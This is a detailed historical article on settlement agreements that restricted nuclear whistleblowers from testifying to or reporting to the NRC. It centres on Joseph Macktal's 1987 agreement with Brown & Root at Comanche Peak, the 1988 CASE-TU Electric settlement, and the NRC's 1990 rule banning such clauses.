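# Restrictive settlement agreements and the NRC ban on gagging nuclear whistleblowers

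## How nuclear workers could complain, and why companies settled with them

A restrictive settlement agreement is a settlement with a term that forbids, limits or discourages giving information to a regulator. In the 1980s some companies in the US nuclear industry signed such agreements with workers who had complained of retaliation for raising safety problems. One agreement, between former worker Joseph Macktal and the contractor Brown & Root, concerned the Comanche Peak plant in Texas and led to a long dispute. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, banned such terms in agreements affecting employment. The file on that rule, the NRC's *Preserving the Free Flow of Information to the Commission* (1989), contains letters from utilities, contractors, a citizens' group and a workers' lawyer that explain much about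 why people signed these agreements. From 2024 critics raised similar objections to the contracts that artificial intelligence companies asked departing employees to sign.

### Why the NRC needed to hear from workers

A company, usually an electric utility, builds a nuclear plant under an NRC construction permit and then needs a licence to run it. The company that holds the licence, called the licensee, is responsible to the NRC for its own licensed work and that of its contractors.

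The NRC has never tried to check all of that work. Its inspectors took samples because, the agency explained, its resources at any one plant were a small fraction of what it required the utility to spend on inspection and quality control. *Quality Assurance in the Construction of Nuclear Powerplants* (1981), by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), restates the GAO's 1978 findings that NRC inspectors did little independent testing, spent little time watching construction, and did not routinely talk to the workers. They spent much of their time on site reading documents and the utilities' own audit reports. The NRC replied to the 1978 findings that its regulations required licensees and contractors to run formal quality assurance programmes with extensive inspection of their own.

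That arrangement left a good deal of knowledge with the companies' employees. Once concrete covers a weld, the welder and the inspector who signed for it may be the only ones who know how well they did the job. If the paperwork is wrong, an NRC official will not learn that by reading it.

A licensing board, the NRC panel that hears evidence and objections before a plant may operate, had the same difficulty. It decides whether to authorise a licence on the evidence in its record, and the parties have a duty to keep it informed of anything relevant. Those parties can include intervenors, the outside groups or people whom the board admits to the hearing. Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, a citizens' group that supported the 1990 rule, argued in a letter to the NRC that the Atomic Energy Act requires the hearing to cover every issue an intervenor raises that is material to the decision. But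 the intervenor has to support the objection, and if a whistleblower with "crucial or even unique knowledge" does not take part, the group said, the board will either refuse to admit the objection or dispose of it before any hearing. The group had an interest in making this argument, but the reasoning is sound because an outsider cannot prove bad workmanship inside a closed construction site without someone who was there.

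### A complaint under Section 210

In 1978 Congress added Section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act, the 1974 law that created the NRC. The section barred licensees, licence applicants, and their contractors and subcontractors from dismissing or otherwise penalising a worker for starting a proceeding under the nuclear safety laws, testifying in one, or assisting in any other action to carry out the laws' purposes.

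It was unclear whether the law protected complaints made to one's own employer. In a case brought by Brown & Root, the federal appeals court covering Texas ruled in 1984 that it did not. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992) lists two other appeals courts and the Secretary of Labor as taking the opposite view. As a result, a worker at Comanche Peak, in Texas, had stronger legal protection after complaining to the government than after complaining to a supervisor.

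The Department of Labor's *Procedures for the Handling of Discrimination Complaints Under Federal Employee Protection Statutes* (1980) set out the steps of a complaint. A worker had 30 days from the alleged retaliation to file. The complaint had to be in writing, but there was no set form, and another person could file it on the worker's behalf.

Workers had 30 days to file a complaint, which is not long for someone who has just lost a job. Billie Pirner Garde, a lawyer who represented nuclear whistleblowers, told the NRC in September 1989 that the deadline shut out many otherwise legitimate complaints. (Garde had represented Macktal in his settlement, and by then he was suing her.) The case of *Rose v. Secretary of the Dept. of Labor* supports her claim. In 1986 an appeals court sent it back so that the Labor Department could issue a proper notice, and one of the judges, George Edwards,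 wrote that Congress had meant to encourage employees to report unsafe practices. The department then found that the worker had filed too late, and in 1991 the court upheld the dismissal of the complaint. Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1992, when it also renumbered the provision as Section 211.

When the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division received a complaint, it notified the employer and the NRC and had 30 days to investigate. Its staff could enter the workplace, copy records and question other employees. They then sent both sides a written finding with reasons. The losing side had five calendar days to send a telegram requesting a hearing. If it didn't, the finding became the Secretary of Labor's final order.

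The hearing took place before an administrative law judge, a department official who hears cases. It was open to the public and, where possible, held within 75 miles of the worker's home. The worker had to prove that protected activity was a motivating factor in what the employer did. If the worker did, the employer had to show that it would have made the same decision anyway. The judge had 20 days after the hearing to recommend a decision, and the Secretary was supposed to issue a final order within 90 days of receiving the original complaint.

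A worker who won could get the job back with back pay, compensatory damages, and the costs of the case, including fees for lawyers and expert witnesses. Either side then had 60 days to appeal the order to a federal court of appeals. Section 210 did not provide for punitive damages, and Garde thought companies therefore had little to fear from fighting every claim.

Cases often took much longer than 90 days. Carolyn Larry, who worked in the security department at Detroit Edison's Fermi plant, won before an administrative law judge in October 1986, but the Secretary did not order relief until June 1991. According to the Department of Labor, a congressman cited her experience when Congress changed the law so that workers would get reinstatement and back pay on the judge's recommendation, without waiting for the Secretary.

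### The Labor Department's job and the NRC's

A Section 210 case decided only whether an employer had punished a worker and what it owed the worker for that. The NRC was responsible for safety questions, such as whether welds were sound. Retaliation also broke NRC regulations, so the agency could act against the licensee whatever happened to the worker's claim.

The *MOU Between the NRC and DOL* (1982) divided responsibility for complaints between the NRC and the Department of Labor. The Labor Department could order an employer to reinstate a worker and pay compensation. The NRC could not directly provide a remedy to an employee, but it could fine a licensee or refuse, suspend or revoke a licence. The Labor Department agreed to send the NRC each complaint and the decisions and orders that followed, and to tell it when a worker and an employer reached an agreement. Neither the memorandum nor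 its working procedures required the department to send the text of the agreement, so the NRC could learn that a case had ended without learning the terms.

On paper, the NRC could investigate and punish retaliation without waiting for the Labor Department. *Ellis Fischel State Cancer Hospital*, an NRC staff position from 1981, affirmed that the department's role did not reduce this power. In 1985 the NRC's enforcement director, James Taylor, rejected Duke Power's argument that the NRC could find a violation only after the Labor Department had found one. Taylor wrote that a worker might settle for personal reasons, and that the conditions that led to the retaliation could still affect everyone else on the site.

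In practice, the working procedures meant that the NRC would not normally open an investigation while the Labor Department was conducting one, or after the department had found no violation. Garde alleged that the NRC had left the subject almost entirely to the Labor Department. She cited Sam Thompson, a security manager at Fermi who complained in 1986 and later settled. When Thompson asked what the NRC had done about his treatment, its regional office replied in February 1989 that it would consider enforcement once the Secretary of Labor had ruled. Garde said no ruling would ever come because Thompson had settled. In its 1990 notice, the NRC did not answer criticism of its enforcement record, which it said was outside the scope of the rule. It passed the comments to its Office of Enforcement.

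If Garde's account is right, a settlement could close the worker's claim and also leave the NRC waiting for a decision that the settlement had made unnecessary.

### Why both sides preferred to settle

Workers settled because a case could run for years and they recovered legal costs only if they won. A settlement brought money at once and let the worker, as Garde put it, "fade into the background". Garde objected to the idea that a dismissed employee ought to become a martyr for the public's benefit.

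Northeast Utilities, which ran the Haddam Neck and Millstone plants in Connecticut, told the NRC that a company had a legitimate interest in knowing that a settled case was over. It did not want a former employee to keep old safety concerns as "leverage", bring the same claims again, or denigrate the company in the press. Garde, from the other side of these disputes, agreed that companies worried about the press. She said that workers went to reporters and legislators because the NRC did not respond, and that licensees often settled simply to get off the front pages. She did not accept that this necessarily meant paying for silence about safety.

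In its 1990 notice, the NRC said that it too generally supported settlements, because they could give employees a remedy without litigation. The law set few rules for their contents. Under Section 210, the Secretary could not end a case by settlement without the worker's consent, but the 1980 procedures had no section on settlements, which left the drafting to the two sides' lawyers.

In an ordinary settlement, the company paid the worker a sum, and sometimes took the worker back or gave credit for past service. The worker released the company from further claims, and both kept the amount confidential. Garde called secrecy agreements offensive to open government. She thought the parties could keep terms like these private, but not the safety information that had come up in the case.

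### Four promises that are easy to confuse

Suppose a contractor dismisses an inspector who questioned a batch of welds, and the two sides settle. The agreement might contain any of the following promises, which differ considerably in their effects.

- **A release of claims.** The inspector gives up the right to pursue the contractor over the dismissal. The inspector can still tell anyone about the welds.
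- **Secrecy about the sum.** The inspector may not reveal how much the contractor paid. Again, the welds are a separate matter.
- **A promise not to testify.** The inspector may telephone the NRC but will not appear voluntarily before a licensing board. A stricter version obliges the inspector to resist a subpoena, an order to give evidence.
- **A promise not to report.** The inspector will not take the concern to the NRC at all.

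A settlement is restrictive if it includes a silence clause, such as a promise not to testify or not to report.

The Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company, which ran the Perry plant in Ohio, doubted that anyone could make the distinction so clearly. It told the NRC that a worker who has taken the company's money no longer has a selfish reason to complain to the agency, so any settlement might be said to "discourage" reporting. The argument has some merit, because a grievance is a strong motive to complain and a payment may well remove it. But an inspector who has signed only a release can still change their mind and call the NRC without breaking the contract. Promising silence as well would expose the inspector to a lawsuit, or at least give them reason to fear one.

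A promise not to testify can do harm even if the inspector remains free to call the NRC. It may barely hinder the NRC's own inspectors, who can follow up the call. But the licensing board has to decide on the evidence in its record, and the intervenor, who may not know about the call, loses a witness. The board then hears the contractor's account of the welds with nobody from the site to contradict it.

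Northeast Utilities and Garde made a better case for some restraint. They argued, in different ways, that the parties should be able to end their dispute once the worker has told the NRC everything. But neither the worker nor the company can be sure what counts as everything. A worker may not see the importance of a detail until an NRC engineer asks about it or a company witness describes the same work differently to a licensing board.

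The silence clauses also need separate treatment because they can harm people who never agreed to them. An inspector who releases a claim for back pay bears the loss and has agreed to the amount paid for it, and much the same is true of keeping the sum secret. But the condition of the welds matters to other workers at the plant, people who live near it, the intervenor with a right to be heard, and the board that must decide whether the plant may run. None of them signs the agreement or receives any of the money. The company and the inspector can both gain while people who do not know about the agreement bear the risk, so the signers' consent does not ensure that the agreement is fair. US courts and agencies can refuse to enforce a contract term that harms the public in this way, calling it void as against public policy. In 1990 the NRC went further, concluding that a contract to withhold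 significant safety information from it "could itself be a threat to safety".

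## Joseph Macktal's agreement with Brown & Root, 1985 to 1987

Comanche Peak has two reactors and lies between Glen Rose and Granbury, about 75 miles southwest of Dallas (The Texas Observer, *Critical Compromise*, 1989). Texas Utilities Electric (TU Electric) was its main owner, and Brown & Root built it. In 1984 TU Electric thought the plant was substantially complete and asked the licensing board for permission to run it. But workers and inspectors had been telling intervenors about hazards, and the NRC sent a team of 75 consultants and investigators to reinspect the plant (The Texas Observer, 1987).

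The Citizens Association for Sound Energy (CASE), led by Juanita Ellis, was the intervenor in the licensing hearing. Its lawyers included Billie Garde, who worked with the Government Accountability Project, a group that represents whistleblowers, and Anthony Roisman of Trial Lawyers for Public Justice. Garde described the hearing under oath in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Investigative Interview of Billie Pirner Garde* (1989). CASE had one objection left, that quality control at the plant had broken down. Half of the argument concerned harassment, because if inspectors had been too frightened to write down defects, nobody could rely on the plant's records. Garde said that the board had heard almost 100 witnesses on this by early 1985. She also said that reinspection and repairs helped raise the plant's cost from $3.5 billion in 1984 to about $10 billion in 1989.

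A Comanche Peak worker who said Brown & Root had harassed him had a labour claim and was also a possible witness on whether the plant should open.

### Macktal's complaint

Joseph Macktal worked for Brown & Root at the site as an electrician and electrical foreman from 31 January 1985 to 2 January 1986. He set out his story in an affidavit of September 1988, which Griffin (1988), a lawyer for another citizens' group, filed with the NRC. Macktal alleged five kinds of defect:

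- contamination of the stainless steel conduit that holds electrical cable
- falsified training sheets and "travelers", the papers that accompany a job through its inspections
- poor accounting for documents and materials
- bad design, manufacture and installation of conduit and safety-related circuits, including their bolts and supports
- improper changes on site to equipment from outside suppliers

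Macktal took safety concerns to SAFETEAM, TU Electric's programme for receiving workers' reports. He alleged that managers then demoted and harassed him until he had no real choice but to leave, which lawyers call constructive discharge.

The companies denied Macktal's claims. Louis Austin, then Brown & Root's president, said in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Investigative Interview of T. Louis Austin, Jr* (1989) that Macktal had asked to go back from foreman to craftsman and had then quit, and that neither the safety concerns nor the harassment claims had turned out to be valid. TU Electric told Korosec that Macktal resigned a day after being counselled for chronic absenteeism (*Senate panel to study Comanche Peak pacts*, 1989).

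Macktal filed a Section 210 complaint on 3 February 1986. In March Brown & Root offered to take him back as an electrician, without back pay. Garde said he refused mainly because he wanted to return as a foreman. Austin recalled later offering back pay and a job elsewhere if Macktal dropped the complaint, but this came to nothing. (Their talks included a meeting in a motel, which the NRC later investigated.)

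Macktal was also talking to the NRC during the same months. An agency letter reproduced with Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (1990) mentions an interview with him scheduled for 11 March 1986. In his affidavit, he said he gave the NRC staff all five allegations in confidence, but the staff failed to deal with them properly. He came to believe he had to bypass the staff and go to the licensing board. He also said Garde and Ellis had told him early in 1986 that CASE would call him as a witness before the board.

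Macktal's labour case reached a hearing in Dallas on 18 November 1986. The 1984 appeals court ruling on complaints made only to an employer was an obstacle, because he had not contacted the NRC or any other agency before he left his job. Garde planned to argue that SAFETEAM was acting as a kind of government body, or that Macktal would clearly have gone to the NRC next. By Garde's account, the judge, Vivian Schreter Murray, told the lawyers in chambers that she would not hear evidence for either theory and would dismiss the case if Macktal had never approached the government. She then left them to discuss a settlement.

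By the end of the day they had agreed on $35,000. According to Garde, Macktal had very little left to bargain with as a complainant, but as a potential witness he still had something Brown & Root wanted.

### The terms

Much of the written agreement, dated 2 January 1987, was ordinary. Neither side admitted anything. Macktal released Brown & Root, TU Electric, the plant's other owners, SAFETEAM and all their staff from any claim arising from his job, and Garde agreed to have the case dismissed for good. Brown & Root agreed to remove his last memorandum and his termination slip from his personnel file, substitute a slip saying he had left for personal reasons, and tell future employers only his dates, job titles and pay.

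The company would send one cheque for $35,000, payable jointly to Macktal and Garde. Of this, $15,000 went to Macktal and $20,000 to his lawyers, as Peterson (1989), in *NRC Knew of Whistle-Blower Payment*, reported and Garde confirmed. (Korosec's article gives a total of $50,000, which does not match the agreement.)

In paragraph 3, the silence clause, the lawyers Garde and Roisman and their two organisations promised not to call Macktal as a witness, or bring him in as a party, in any current or future court or agency proceeding in which they opposed the Comanche Peak companies. They also promised to do nothing to suggest to any other lawyer, party, agency or court that it should call him. Macktal promised not to appear voluntarily in any such proceeding. If he received a subpoena, he had to notify Brown & Root immediately in writing and take "all reasonable steps" to resist it, including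 any reasonable steps the company's representatives suggested.

*Completed OI Investigation Regarding Alleged Improprieties by Brown & Root* (Taylor 1990), an NRC staff paper, summarises paragraph 3 as a promise not to appear voluntarily before the licensing board. That was the paragraph's most important effect, but its text does not mention the board. It covered the licensing hearing because Garde and Roisman were CASE's lawyers there, and it would also have covered another worker's lawsuit if they were acting for that worker. Macktal's later lawyers, in a brief that Griffin also filed, alleged that it had already affected another worker's case. A worker named Hasan had testified that SAFETEAM leaked the names of people who confided in it, and his counsel asked Garde for a witness to support this. According to the brief, the settlement prevented her from naming Macktal.

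### What Macktal could still tell the NRC

Paragraph 3 did not expressly stop Macktal from telephoning an NRC inspector, writing to the agency or answering its questions in private. Macktal believed the agreement barred him from giving the NRC his remaining information at all, but Stello, the agency's senior staff official, thought the written terms did not clearly support this (*Request for Investigation*, 1989).

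Stello was right about the wording, but a former electrician could reasonably have been less sure. The agreement had no sentence exempting reports to a regulator. It also did not specify whether an NRC investigation counted as an "administrative proceeding", and Macktal's later lawyers argued that it did.

Paragraph 8 kept all the terms secret, not just the sum. If Macktal revealed any of them before 1 January 1995, Brown & Root could sue to recover everything it had paid, with interest and legal fees. A disclosure by his lawyers would count as his own, and even describing the settlement as "generous" would be a breach. If the law required him to reveal the terms, he first had to warn Brown & Root and give it a chance to object. Macktal could therefore tell the NRC about a badly installed circuit, but he could not safely show the agency the clause on testimony and ask whether he was allowed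 to testify about it.

### Whether he consented

According to Korosec, Macktal said he never signed the agreement, but in his affidavit Macktal said he "signed the settlement under duress". He could say both because there were two documents. Garde, Roisman and Brown & Root's lawyer, Richard Walker, signed the ten-page agreement that contained the silence clause. Macktal signed only a two-page release, on 7 January 1987. The release refers to the agreement "executed on behalf of myself" and states that he was acting voluntarily.

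Garde told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the lawyers had taken Macktal's name off the signature page, with his consent, so he would get his money sooner. She admitted sending him the agreement to sign would have added only a couple of days. That was a poor reason to omit his signature, because he was the only person whose testimony the agreement restricted.

Macktal alleged that the pressure on him to settle began at the November hearing, when Garde refused to let him attend the discussions in chambers. He said she and Roisman then told him that if he turned down the offer, he would have to pay the Government Accountability Project $12,000 in expenses before they would continue, although they knew he was unemployed. He agreed to settle, on the understanding that the parties would complete the papers within 30 days.

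On 26 December, Macktal said, he told Garde by telephone that he wanted a trial and was going to the newspapers. His affidavit includes what he calls verifiable excerpts from the call. In them, Garde tells him that he can no longer refuse, that Brown & Root will sue him for breach, and that her organisation could not meet its payroll the week before and was waiting for the settlement money to pay its bills. Three days later, by Macktal's account, Roisman warned him that if he went to the press, the companies would "pursue you to the ends of the earth" to collect on a judgment.

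Garde denied coercing him. She said that on the day of the hearing she and Roisman had gone through the terms with him one by one, including the promise not to testify, and that he had shaken their hands and thanked them. She said he had always owed the expenses, but she had never demanded payment as a condition of going to trial. She conceded that the retainer agreement was unclear about when he would owe them. In December he was angry because the money was late and he needed it for a property purchase. She acknowledged that he "may have felt pressured by the situation".

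The excerpts partly support both accounts. As Garde said, Macktal complains that Brown & Root missed the 30-day deadline. But he also says repeatedly that he does not want a settlement, and when Garde asks whether exposing the story is worth $15,000 to him, he says yes. If the excerpts are accurate, they are hard to reconcile with Garde's statement that he "never wavered" in wanting to go through with the settlement. However, Macktal chose which parts of the call to quote, and the excerpts don't show whether he was already bound by what he had accepted in November.

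His lawyers also had interests of their own. Their organisations would receive more of the money than he would, and they were representing CASE in the hearing from which the agreement excluded him. Garde had been a law student when she took the case and had qualified only that September.

### Why Brown & Root wanted the clause

Garde said that Walker proposed the clause. By her account, he told the lawyers at the November talks that he was losing credibility with his client because every case he settled with Garde and Roisman later caused him trouble somewhere else. The two sides agreed to the clause that month, but in December Garde sent McNeal Watkins, another of the company's lawyers, a draft without what she called the "gag order paragraph". Walker then redrafted the papers.

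Brown & Root told Burns (1989), in *Workers paid not to testify*, that it had paid Macktal to limit litigation costs and that the clause was meant to save it from defending against his labour complaint in another forum. It also said he had had ample opportunity to give the NRC any safety information before he signed. A TU Electric spokesman told Korosec that the clause was meant to stop Macktal from volunteering as a hostile witness in court and was "not aimed at safety". Austin said he had no part in the wording.

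Brown & Root plausibly did not want to fight the same case twice, but the release already stopped Macktal from suing again. The NRC's investigator, Virginia Van Cleave, raised this with Garde, who replied that earlier claimants had also signed releases but still became part of the harassment case before the licensing board. Unlike a release, a promise not to testify could prevent that.

The licensing board was trying to find out whether frightened inspectors had left defects out of the records, and Macktal's treatment was evidence about that. The hearing was not really a second trial of his complaint, since he stood to win nothing there. Paragraph 3 applied as much to anything he might have said about wiring as to harassment, and Brown & Root would not have needed to defend the wiring in a retaliation case.

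Garde said Macktal's side accepted the clause because they lost nothing by it. She and Roisman had already put dozens of whistleblowers on the stand and had decided not to add Macktal. She thought he had raised some valid safety issues but would not survive cross-examination. For example, he had told her that a supervisor wrote on his termination slip that harassment had forced him out, but Macktal then admitted in a deposition that he had written it himself. Ellis had not signed the agreement and could still call him to testify.

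Yet Garde also told Van Cleave that the companies had "a lot to lose" from Macktal's testimony. The board had heard about intimidation in earlier years, and Macktal could have said that it was still going on in 1985. Van Cleave said she could not see how the same clause helped both sides. Garde answered that a witness is a risk to everyone, which is a reasonable view of trial tactics. But the board sometimes called witnesses itself and might have wanted to hear Macktal even if CASE did not, and the agreement forbade the lawyers who knew most about him to suggest calling him.

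It is doubtful that the clause actually kept safety information from the NRC. In 1988 Macktal listed further concerns that he said the agreement had stopped him from raising, including the plant's Kapton-insulated wiring and the design of its backup safety systems. But he had spoken to NRC staff months before the agreement. He claimed that Garde had told him then to hold back some safety concerns. She said she had only asked him to leave harassment out of one interview, because he had already described it to another NRC office, and that she had worked from an outline to make sure he covered everything. In about June 1987 Macktal wrote to the Secretary of Labor to ask for his hearing back. The copy attached to his affidavit describes threats and duress but does not mention safety. According to Taylor, the NRC's technical staff learned nothing new when they interviewed Macktal in September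 1989.

Brown & Root later relied on this. The Department of Labor's *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993) records the company's argument that paragraph 3 was "entirely moot and unenforceable" because Macktal had already told everything he knew. The company had not said so in the agreement, and the threat of a lawsuit would have mattered to him.

### The Gregory release

Garde had modelled her draft on an earlier settlement between Brown & Root and Meddie Gregory, who worked with quality documents at Comanche Peak. Most of what is known about that settlement comes from Garde's side, in Roisman (1987), *Motion for Reconsideration*, and Garde's attached affidavit.

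Gregory gave the NRC information in confidence between March and June 1984, and Brown & Root laid her off that July. Labor Department investigators found that the company had laid her off for activity that Section 210 protected and ordered it to reinstate her with back pay. Brown & Root appealed, and a judge heard the case in November.

Soon afterwards doctors diagnosed Gregory with terminal cancer. The hospital would not operate without insurance or some other assurance of payment. Garde said she tried the Veterans Administration and a local bank before asking Brown & Root to restore Gregory's health cover until the case was decided. The company's lawyer, Bruce Downey, replied that it would do so only in return for a full release.

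Gregory accepted. She got nominal reinstatement without pay, which made her eligible for insurance, a $1,140 loan and help with an electricity bill. In return, she gave up her claims against Brown & Root and all the plant's owners, and the chance to join other workers who were suing. Garde thought the case was worth far more, but she acknowledged that Brown & Root had acted within the law and that Downey had personally done more for Gregory than he had to. Brown & Root defended the settlement as proper.

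In his motion, Roisman objected that the release barred Gregory from suing on her own claims. He did not describe any promise to stay silent, avoid the NRC or refuse to testify, so on his account the release was not a restrictive settlement agreement. He did allege that it kept her quiet in practice, because Brown & Root controlled the employment status on which her insurance depended and she would not risk a dispute over the release while she needed treatment. Her lawyers told the licensing board about the settlement only after she died in 1987.

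## The 1988 settlement that ended the Comanche Peak hearings

About eighteen months after the lawyers signed Macktal's agreement, CASE reached its own settlement with TU Electric. CASE dropped its challenge to the plant's licence. In return it got $4.5 million, a seat on a committee that reviewed safety at the plant, and continued access to the site. TU Electric also agreed to try to settle the claims of workers who had complained of retaliation or helped CASE, for up to $5.5 million in total.

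Critics called the settlement a payment for silence, a charge that covers three complaints. A worker who took the money might have lost the right to talk to the NRC, the public might have lost its hearing, or CASE might have given up any real influence over the plant. The evidence for each complaint differs.

### What CASE had brought to light

Juanita Ellis, a church secretary, organised CASE in 1974. It was one of three groups that intervened in the licensing case, and by early 1982 the other two had withdrawn. In a filing with the NRC, CASE (1993) pointed out that there would have been no public hearing if the three groups had not asked for one. It added that at first it had no whistleblowers willing to testify.

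In 1983 the licensing board ruled against TU Electric. William Counsil, who later ran the company's nuclear operations, said in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Status of Comanche Peak* (1989) that the decision effectively required the company to file a plan for dealing with the intervenors' concerns, mainly about pipes and their supports. *The Co-opting of CASE* (Aronson, 1989) described a much harsher ruling, in which the board refused to approve a licence, rebuked the NRC's staff for "acquiescing" in sloppy work, and ordered TU Electric to reinspect and rebuild the whole project.

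The NRC team that came in 1984 spent 20,000 inspector hours at the plant in ten weeks. TU Electric set up a team of outside experts, who worked for four years. It also hired three engineering firms to check the design of the safety systems and compare it with what the builders had installed. The outside experts found "some weaknesses" in the company's earlier programmes but thought the programmes adequate once the company had made certain corrections. The hearings stopped in January 1985 while this work went on.

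By 1988 CASE's main complaint was about the pipe supports. The Texas Observer reported that there were tens of thousands of them, and that CASE argued TU Electric had not tested whether they could withstand the stress of pipes heating up and expanding in an accident.

In a letter accompanying the settlement offer, Counsil credited CASE with revealing defects in the design of "substantial portions of the plant" that nobody else, including TU Electric, had fully recognised. He was trying to win Ellis over, and he had joined the company only in May 1985, so the faults he admitted were largely his predecessors'. But the company is unlikely to have paid for years of reinspection and redesign if CASE had found nothing.

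### The terms of the bargain

The case ended quickly. On 28 April 1988 CASE filed a list of piping and pipe-support issues, according to a progress report to the NRC. In mid-June TU Electric (1988) gave notice of meetings with CASE and a plant tour from 23 to 25 June. CASE and the company signed their agreement on 28 June. Two days later the NRC staff joined them in a stipulation of agreed terms for the licensing board. On 13 July the board dismissed both the licensing case and a related one about the construction permit for Unit 1.

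A few months later, Jeff Posey described in D Magazine what CASE would get apart from money. TU Electric would continue its corrective programmes, consult CASE about all changes to the plant and tell it the findings of all inspections. Ellis would sit on the nine-member Operations Review Committee for five years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Summary of Meeting on September 22, 1988* (1988) refers to a place for Ellis or her designated alternate. Garde was probably the alternate, although the Texas Observer reported that she would sit on the committee as well as Ellis.

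Counsil told the NRC that CASE had "expressly reserved the right" to take any safety concern to the agency. Paragraph 3 of Macktal's agreement contained no sentence reserving that right.

The agreement also dealt with workers, and a January 1990 NRC staff letter that CASE attached to its 1993 filing summarises those terms. TU Electric promised to keep negotiating in good faith over pending employment discrimination claims against itself and its contractors, and to negotiate with people whom CASE named as having helped it in the licensing case. The parties attached a sample of the release that these people would sign.

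### Where the $10 million went

The Texas Observer reported that the settlement provided $4.5 million for CASE and $5.5 million for whistleblowers, some of whom had lost their jobs after reporting construction problems. Aronson wrote that CASE had received "a secret $10 million cash payment", but that was the total for both groups. Posey described CASE's share as payment for almost a decade of expenses, with part of it reimbursing Ellis for her own.

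Accounts differ on how many workers shared the $5.5 million. The Texas Observer put the number at about 50. Senate staff told Korosec that the settlements involved 11 workers, which the company would neither confirm nor deny. According to the NRC staff, CASE did not name the people who had helped it until the middle of 1989, after Korosec's article appeared, so the Senate staff may have counted only workers with lawsuits or Labor Department complaints.

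The main agreement was not secret either. The licensing board attached it and the stipulation to its dismissal order in July 1988. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (1989) lists the agreement, 81 pages long with its exhibits, among papers already available in the agency's public document room.

But the staff letter says that, as far as the staff knew, the settlements of the workers' Labor Department complaints were not public. A resident of Glen Rose could read TU Electric's promise to negotiate and the sample release, but not what each complainant had signed. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *FOIA Request* (1989), from a law firm that also represented Macktal, objected that a public settlement depended on the secret terms of private ones. This is a better objection than Aronson's, because the public had an interest in whether those terms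 restricted what workers could report.

### Whether TU Electric bought CASE off

Joanne Doroshow, a Washington lawyer and associate of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, told Posey she thought the money had decided the matter for Ellis. She doubted the agreement was worth anything. Most Washington consumer groups were more cautious. Ken Bossong of Public Citizen, for example, said his group respected CASE and would wait a year or two before judging the unprecedented deal.

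In Texas, much of the criticism came from Citizens for Fair Utility Regulation, one of the two groups that had withdrawn by 1982. It tried to return after CASE settled, but the NRC refused. Its spokeswoman, Betty Brink, told The Texas Observer that $10 million was "like a penny" to a company with $9 billion invested in the plant. She thought TU Electric knew it could get a licence once no public interest group was watching.

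Ellis told Posey, "We've won". She said she still opposed opening the plant, but that if it did open, the work had to be done properly. She also said she had never brought up money. TU Electric offered it, and she accepted almost without comment.

That proves little, since an offer can influence someone who did not ask for it. But there are other plausible reasons why CASE settled. It told the NRC in 1993 that it had considered the state of the hearings and its own finances. Ellis had fought the plant for 14 years from a small house so full of documents that she had removed the couch. She had back trouble from long days of sitting in hearings and typing, and her husband had had cancer several times. Lon Burnam, a member of Brink's group, thought she was worn out. He also thought she had never understood how to involve other people, which would help explain why nobody was ready to take over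 from her.

Brink's group alleged to the NRC that CASE had a large economic interest in getting the whistleblowers' claims settled, and that TU Electric would settle them only if CASE withdrew. The NRC staff replied that "the mere fact of a link" between the settlements and the withdrawal had not stopped safety information from reaching the agency. That reply leaves open whether the prospect of money for its allies affected CASE's decision to withdraw.

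CASE had decent reasons to want that money paid, since its witnesses had taken risks and some had lost their jobs. But settling right away might be best for a worker with a pending claim even when more hearings might be better for the public. A group negotiating for both has to weigh their interests against each other, and outsiders cannot easily tell how it did so. Garde's role was similarly awkward because she was CASE's lawyer and, under the settlement, also led sessions teaching TU Electric's managers how to respond to whistleblowers.

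CASE blamed the accusations on former Government Accountability Project staff, who it said resented that CASE had settled without their approval. It noted that the lawyers at Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto had once worked for the project. Both sides therefore had their own reasons for the accounts they gave.

### Whether the workers could still go to the NRC

The staff letter of January 1990 is the best evidence on whether the 1988 settlements contained clauses like Macktal's. Brink's group had raised the question, and NRC officials and lawyers read the papers to answer it.

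| Workers | What the NRC staff read | What they found about reporting to the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Former employees in the Atchison lawsuit, in Texas state court | All the releases | No restriction, and no sentence protecting the right to report; the workers' lawyers had told them that they could |
| Workers who settled three of the four pending Labor Department complaints | All the agreements and releases | An explicit statement that the worker was free to take safety concerns to the NRC |
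| People CASE named as having helped it | A sample release | No restriction; TU Electric's practice was to tell people they could still report when they handed in the signed release |

On this evidence, the settlements were not restrictive. The staff knew of two restrictive Comanche Peak agreements, Macktal's and one other, and said that neither was related to the 1988 settlement. One of the Labor Department complainants continued to talk with the staff after signing.

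The Atchison releases are the least reassuring. A worker reading one would have found no exception and had to rely on a lawyer's advice. But unlike Macktal, the Atchison plaintiffs had not promised to avoid testifying, and most of them had already testified before the board about harassment. The staff added that it had no indication that the plaintiffs knew of unreported safety problems, but this is weak support because a worker who was keeping quiet would have given no indication either.

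In 1993 petitioners trying to delay the licence for Unit 2 filed a handwritten statement by Ronald Jones, whom CASE understood to be one of these plaintiffs. The petitioners alleged that Jones had received "hush money" and that the NRC had therefore never learned of 300 nonconformance reports, the forms on which inspectors record faulty work. Jones said Garde had promised to pass his allegations to CASE, which would take them to the licensing board.

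CASE said it could not speak for Garde but knew of no restriction on Jones and would never have accepted one. It also argued that NRC inspectors had access to every nonconformance report and checked a random selection. It added that Jones could have phoned Ellis at any time in almost five years, or sent the papers anonymously "in a plain brown wrapper". These are fair points about Jones's freedom to report, but they don't show that he knew he had it or that anyone had passed on what he knew.

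Another former worker complained to the NRC in July 1988, within days of the settlement. He claimed that his former lawyer and the Government Accountability Project had made a secret settlement that would have barred him from raising concerns or appearing before the board. The NRC's Office of Investigations took up the claim in 1990 and reported in 1993 that it could not be substantiated. Investigators repeatedly tried and failed to interview him, and his lawyer told them that he had already presented all his concerns. They relied on documents and on the staff's view that the NRC had resolved those concerns.

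After this inquiry, in which it never spoke to the man who made the allegations, the NRC wrote that it lacked sufficient evidence to substantiate them. CASE overstated that finding in the heading of its account, which said the investigators had found no merit in the claim. The Justice Department looked at several Comanche Peak settlements after a Senate hearing in May 1989 and declined to prosecute, also citing insufficient evidence, but said it would reconsider if the NRC found more.

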